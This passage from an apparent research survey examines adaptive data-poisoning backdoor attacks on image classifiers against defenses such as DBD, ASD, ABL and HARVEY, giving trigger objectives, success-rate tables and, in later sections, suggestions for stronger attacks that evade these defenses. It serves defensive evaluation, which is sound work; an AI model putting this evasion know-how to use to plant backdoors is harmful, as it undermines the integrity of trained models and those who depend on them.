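Here $X'$ contains the $M$ images to poison, $G(x;t)$ is an image with the trigger added and $g$ is an encoder that the attacker has trained. The average feature vector of the poisons is $\bar{g}'$, that of clean class $k$ is $\bar{g}_k$, and $d$ is a distance. The first term pulls the poisons together, and the second pushes them as a group away from all $K$ classes. If this separation carried over to DBD's encoder, the poisons would form their own cluster, in which every image had the target label. The final layer would then give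 them a low loss, and they would enter the trusted pool.

The attacker in this test has the whole clean dataset and knows the network's architecture, but can't interfere with training. The trigger covers the full image and can be visible. The attack success rate was 99.70% without a defense and 1.02% with DBD. The model trained with DBD had a clean accuracy of 93.21%.

Huang and colleagues' triggered images must have kept something of the original photographs, although the paper describes the trigger as free to change the image completely. If the trigger had replaced every pixel, the triggered images would all have been identical. Any encoder would have given them the same feature vector, so the poisons would have clustered perfectly without any optimisation. A model would also have assigned them all to the same class, making the ASR exactly 0% or 100%. An attacker who didn't care about stealth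 could therefore have used a simpler attack than the one tested, by replacing each triggered image with the same picture.

The poisons were probably dirty-label, because the paper's general definition of a poisoned dataset gives the target label to whichever images the attacker alters. A clean-label version would be harder to build because the attacker could poison only birds, but would need trucks with the trigger to fall in the same cluster as those birds at test time.

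### Hiding from ASD's trial

In its last stage, ASD trains a copy of the model for one pass on all the labels and trusts the images whose loss drops least. Gao and colleagues designed their main adaptive attack to make poisons and clean images differ less in this respect. A short calculation shows why they chose to work with gradients. In one training step with learning rate $\beta$, the loss $\ell(x)$ on an image drops by roughly

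$$\Delta(x) \approx \beta \; \nabla_\theta \ell(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \bar{\ell}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss over the batch. An image whose own gradient is close to zero barely changes its loss, whatever the rest of the batch contains.

The attacker trains a clean model in advance, with access to the full dataset and knowledge of the victim's architecture, and then looks for a trigger $\delta$ that solves

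$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_p} \big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big\| \; - \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{(x,y) \in D_c} \big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\big\|$$

$D_p$ holds the images to poison and $D_c$ holds the clean ones. The norm signs are an interpretation, since the original formula has none. The second sum is meant to increase the gradients of clean images, but it doesn't contain $\delta$, so the choice of trigger can't change it. In practice the attack only shrinks the gradients of the poisons.

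At a strength of 32 out of 255, the attack had an ASR of 99.8% without a defense. Gao and colleagues also ran it at lower strengths against ABL and DBD. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Largest change per pixel value | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 / 86.1 | 0.2 / 90.4 | 1.1 / 93.2 |
| 8 | 99.7 / 71.6 | 0.7 / 91.2 | 1.3 / 93.5 |
| 16 | 99.8 / 75.1 | 0.8 / 90.4 | 0.9 / 92.8 |
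| 32 | 99.4 / 86.7 | 99.9 / 91.7 | 1.2 / 93.3 |

ABL failed at strengths of 8 and above, so the poisons could create a backdoor at those strengths. DBD's results at 8 and 16 are therefore real successes. The results at 4 are harder to interpret because Gao and colleagues don't report how well such a faint trigger works without a defense.

DBD then failed completely at 32. Its clean accuracy was 91.7%, the highest of its four results, so poor training can't be the reason. The trigger may have been strong enough to survive SimCLR's alterations, as the wave in BackdoorBench's SIG attack probably was. An arbitrary full-image pattern of the same strength would have been a useful control, because if it also defeated DBD, the optimisation would have contributed nothing.

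The paper doesn't give the poisons' labels, which determine how close this test is to a clean-label attack. If the poisons were birds labelled "bird", the trigger made them fit their label better, which is almost what Narcissus does. If they were trucks labelled "bird", the trigger had to make a truck look like a bird to the attacker's model.

A clean-label attacker needs this method less, because ASD's last rule will probably put a clear photograph of a bird in the trusted pool anyway. An attack that only shrinks gradients helps the poison get into that pool but does not make it useful there.

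### Misleading the pseudo-labels

Gao and colleagues aimed their other attack at the images that have lost their labels. If the model sees a triggered truck as a bird, MixMatch will give it the pseudo-label "bird" and restore the link that the attacker wanted. The trigger therefore moves the poisons towards the target class in the features of a trained model $g$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in D_p} g(x+\delta) \; - \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x \in D_t} g(x) \right\|_2$$

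where $D_t$ contains clean images of the target class. The ASR was 99.9% without a defense and 1.5% with ASD, at a clean accuracy of 93.7%. The paper gives no result for DBD.

This resembles feature collision in reverse. In the hidden-trigger attack, the attacker alters bird images until their features match those of triggered truck images. Here the trigger is supposed to make the features of truck images match those of bird images.

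Again, the paper doesn't mention the labels, but the objective makes little sense for clean-label poisons. Images of birds already have features close to the average for birds, so a trigger that changed nothing would nearly meet the objective. For the test to be a serious attack, it must have used images from other classes, as ordinary dirty-label poisons would.

Matching averages is also a weak requirement. If half the triggered trucks lay far to one side of the birds and half equally far to the other, the two averages would coincide even though no truck was near a bird. Feature collision is a stricter test because it pairs individual images.

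### Does poor transfer explain the failures?

Both groups think the triggers failed because they were computed on one model and had to work on another. Huang and colleagues call this the most probable reason, since DBD trains a new encoder from different random weights. Gao and colleagues add that ASD changes its trusted pool after every pass, so a poison that passes as clean under one version of the model may not under the next. They also credit MixMatch, whose alterations and pseudo-labels help destroy the trigger.

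The explanation is plausible, but these tests don't establish it. The undefended victim was also a newly trained model, and the attacks succeeded against it more than 99% of the time. But if the poisons were dirty-label, that success doesn't show that the optimised property transferred, because ordinary training on false labels will teach a network almost any visible pattern. A trigger chosen at random might have worked as well.

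Huang and colleagues don't report two checks that could have tested the explanation. The first is to run the later stages of DBD on the attacker's own encoder. If the attack succeeded there but failed on a new encoder, poor transfer would be the cause. If it failed on both, either the objective was wrong or the later stages stopped it. The second check is to measure whether the poisons clustered in the new encoder.

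Gao and colleagues trained the attacker's model with an ordinary supervised loss and, separately, with a semi-supervised loss, as ASD does. The ASR under ASD stayed below about 5% with either loss, so a mismatch in the type of training is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Other attacks transfer well, at least to victims without a splitting defense. Narcissus worked across nine combinations of attacker's and victim's networks. The attack in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, which alters a compressed representation of the image, had an ASR above 70% in most cases where the two networks differed. On a dataset of 196 car models, its ASR was lower (39.91%) even when the networks matched.

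Choosing suitable photographs may transfer better than computing a pattern, because an unusual photograph tends to be unusual for many networks. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces, with half the target class poisoned. Using a public self-supervised encoder to select the images, they raised SIG's ASR from 29.31% with random images to 62.09%. Selection also raised the ASR against CLP, a defense that prunes suspicious channels from a trained network. With the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR after pruning was 13.07% for random images and 85.83% for selected ones. CLP doesn't sort the training data, so its result is evidence about transfer rather than about the split.

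### Clean-label attacks that needed no adapting

The adaptive attacks look weak beside some that were not designed to evade these defenses. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* compares several defenses on CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes as the target class and half of the aeroplane images poisoned. None of the three clean-label attacks in its table was designed against DBD or ASD. One of them, CTRL, is the attack that Li and colleagues built for self-supervised encoders.

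| Attack | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD | CLIP-guided defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 95.9% | 2.4% | 57.8% | 89.3% | 0.1% |
| SIG | 93.9% | 0.4% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Label-consistent | 98.4% | 5.2% | 98.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy was 89.2% to 92.3% for DBD and 91.2% to 92.2% for ASD, so neither defense was badly trained. SIG's success against ASD fits the expectation that a poison with intact natural content would pass a test based on falling loss. ABL stopped all three attacks, but its clean accuracy was only 82.1% to 88.2%.

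DBD's failure against the label-consistent attack conflicts with the results of Huang and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues, but Zhao and Wressnegger found the same failure in 2025. They also poisoned half of the aeroplanes, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time against DBD on a ResNet-18 with 93.01% clean accuracy. DBD had withheld the labels of only 50.46% of the poisons, about as many as a random split would catch. The exact share is uncertain because the counts in their table fit 5,000 poisons better than the 2,500 they describe. On traffic signs, however, the same version of DBD caught every label-consistent poison and reduced the ASR to zero.

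Both papers used aeroplanes as the target class on CIFAR-10, as did *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, whereas Huang et al. and Gao et al. used cats. The number of poisons also differed, so the target class may not be the whole explanation. But an attacker can choose both, so the simplest adaptations to try are an easily recognised class and a larger share of poisons.

### What a stronger test would do

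The published adaptive attacks start from an optimized trigger, but nobody measured whether it works better than an ordinary one. A stronger test would start from a clean-label attack that already gets past the defense, such as SIG or CTRL, and try to improve it.

To deal with poor transfer, the attacker could optimise the trigger on several encoders with different random weights and architectures, so that it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one. The optimisation should also include the cropping, recolouring and blurring that the defender will apply. Zeng and colleagues did something similar for their physical trigger, and the attack in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* exploits random cropping.

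The attacker's encoders should also train on the poisoned images. Huang and colleagues computed their trigger on an encoder trained with clean data, which had no chance to learn the trigger. DBD's encoder trains on the poisons, so it may represent the trigger differently. Souri and colleagues dealt with this in Sleeper Agent by retraining the substitute network as the poisons changed.

Such a test would require a lot of computation. At the speed that Gao and colleagues measured for DBD's label-free stage, training five encoders would take almost 42 hours before the attacker began optimising the poisons. Retraining the encoders during optimisation would multiply that time. This may discourage researchers more than a determined attacker, who could also approximate the encoders with shorter training or use public ones.

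The attacker needs to optimize the poisons so that the defense classifies them as trusted and the model learns the backdoor from them. The attacker could also combine many mild poisons with a few heavily altered ones, as Connor and Emanuele did against semi-supervised learning.

Whoever runs the test should state the labels and report the ASR without a defense at every strength. It would also help to report how often a model trained without poisons assigns triggered images to the target class. A strong optimised pattern can fool such a model by itself, and no method of sorting the training data could prevent that. Counting the poisons in the trusted pool after each pass would show whether the attack succeeded because the split let poisons in or even though it kept them out.

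### Attacks on later defenses

HARVEY looks for poisons rather than clean images. Zhao and Wressnegger tested it with an attack that needs no substitute model. They replaced part of the training set with copies of a single aeroplane photograph. A network learns a repeated image quickly, so the copies form a group that stands out as much as the poisons do. This was meant to make HARVEY set aside the copies and leave the poisons in the training data.

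The attack failed. When aeroplane was also the target class, the label-consistent attack's ASR was 0.89%, compared with 0.49% without the copies. When the target was car, it was 0.74%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.52% to 91.03% and 89.46%, partly because the copies had replaced useful photographs. Of the six backdoor attacks in the test, WaNet had the highest ASR, at 2.57%.

Poor transfer can't explain this result, because the attacker computes nothing on another model. HARVEY probably resists the copies because it has no fixed quota of suspicious images and can set aside both the copies and the poisons. ABL isolates a fixed 1% of the images, or 500 on CIFAR-10. If an attacker added more than 500 copies and the network learned them faster than the poisons, the copies could fill the quota. ABL would then unlearn one aeroplane photograph and leave the backdoor in place. Zhao and Wressnegger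 didn't try this, and a defender could prevent it by deleting exact duplicates before training.

An adapted version of SIG that uses random patches had an ASR of 100% without the CLIP-guided defense and 1.0% with it. Since SIG leaves labels correct, this is one of the few adaptive tests that clearly involve clean-label poisons. In another test from the same paper, the attacker had put a backdoor in CLIP itself. Even when CLIP and the poisoned data had the same trigger and target class, the ASR was 0.1%. But that test used the BadNets trigger, which the defense can also detect from the model trained on the poisoned data. A faint clean-label trigger would be a harder case.

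*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) defends against backdoors without splitting the data. It adds a small side branch to the network, which tends to learn the trigger first, and trains the main branch to differ from it. The defender then removes the side branch along with the backdoor. In tests on ten existing attacks, four of them clean-label, this defense consistently reduced the ASR to about 1% or less.

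An ablation experiment shows why clean-label poisons can still be difficult for this defense. Without the loss term that reinforces what the side branch has learned, the ASR fell to zero for BadNets and Blended but was 80.94% for SIG. In a SIG image, the trigger competes with the natural features of the target class, so the side branch learns the trigger less strongly. The complete defense reduced SIG's ASR to zero. The side branch might not capture optimised triggers with more complex content, which the paper leaves to future work.

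Researchers other than the defenders have mostly designed attacks against other kinds of defense. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) attacks defenses that rely on poisons forming their own cluster in an ordinary network's features. Its poisons mix with clean images in those features, partly because some triggered images keep their true labels, which trains the model not to rely on the trigger alone. SPECTRE, which the paper describes as the strongest defense of this kind, had removed almost all the poisons of six earlier attacks.

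This strategy doesn't carry over directly to DBD, which is already designed for poisons that lie among clean images of their true class. A triggered truck that kept the label "truck" would help the defender, because DBD's final layer would be trained on a triggered image outside the target class. A clean-label attacker doesn't need such images to make the poisons blend in, since a triggered bird that lies among other birds already has the right label.
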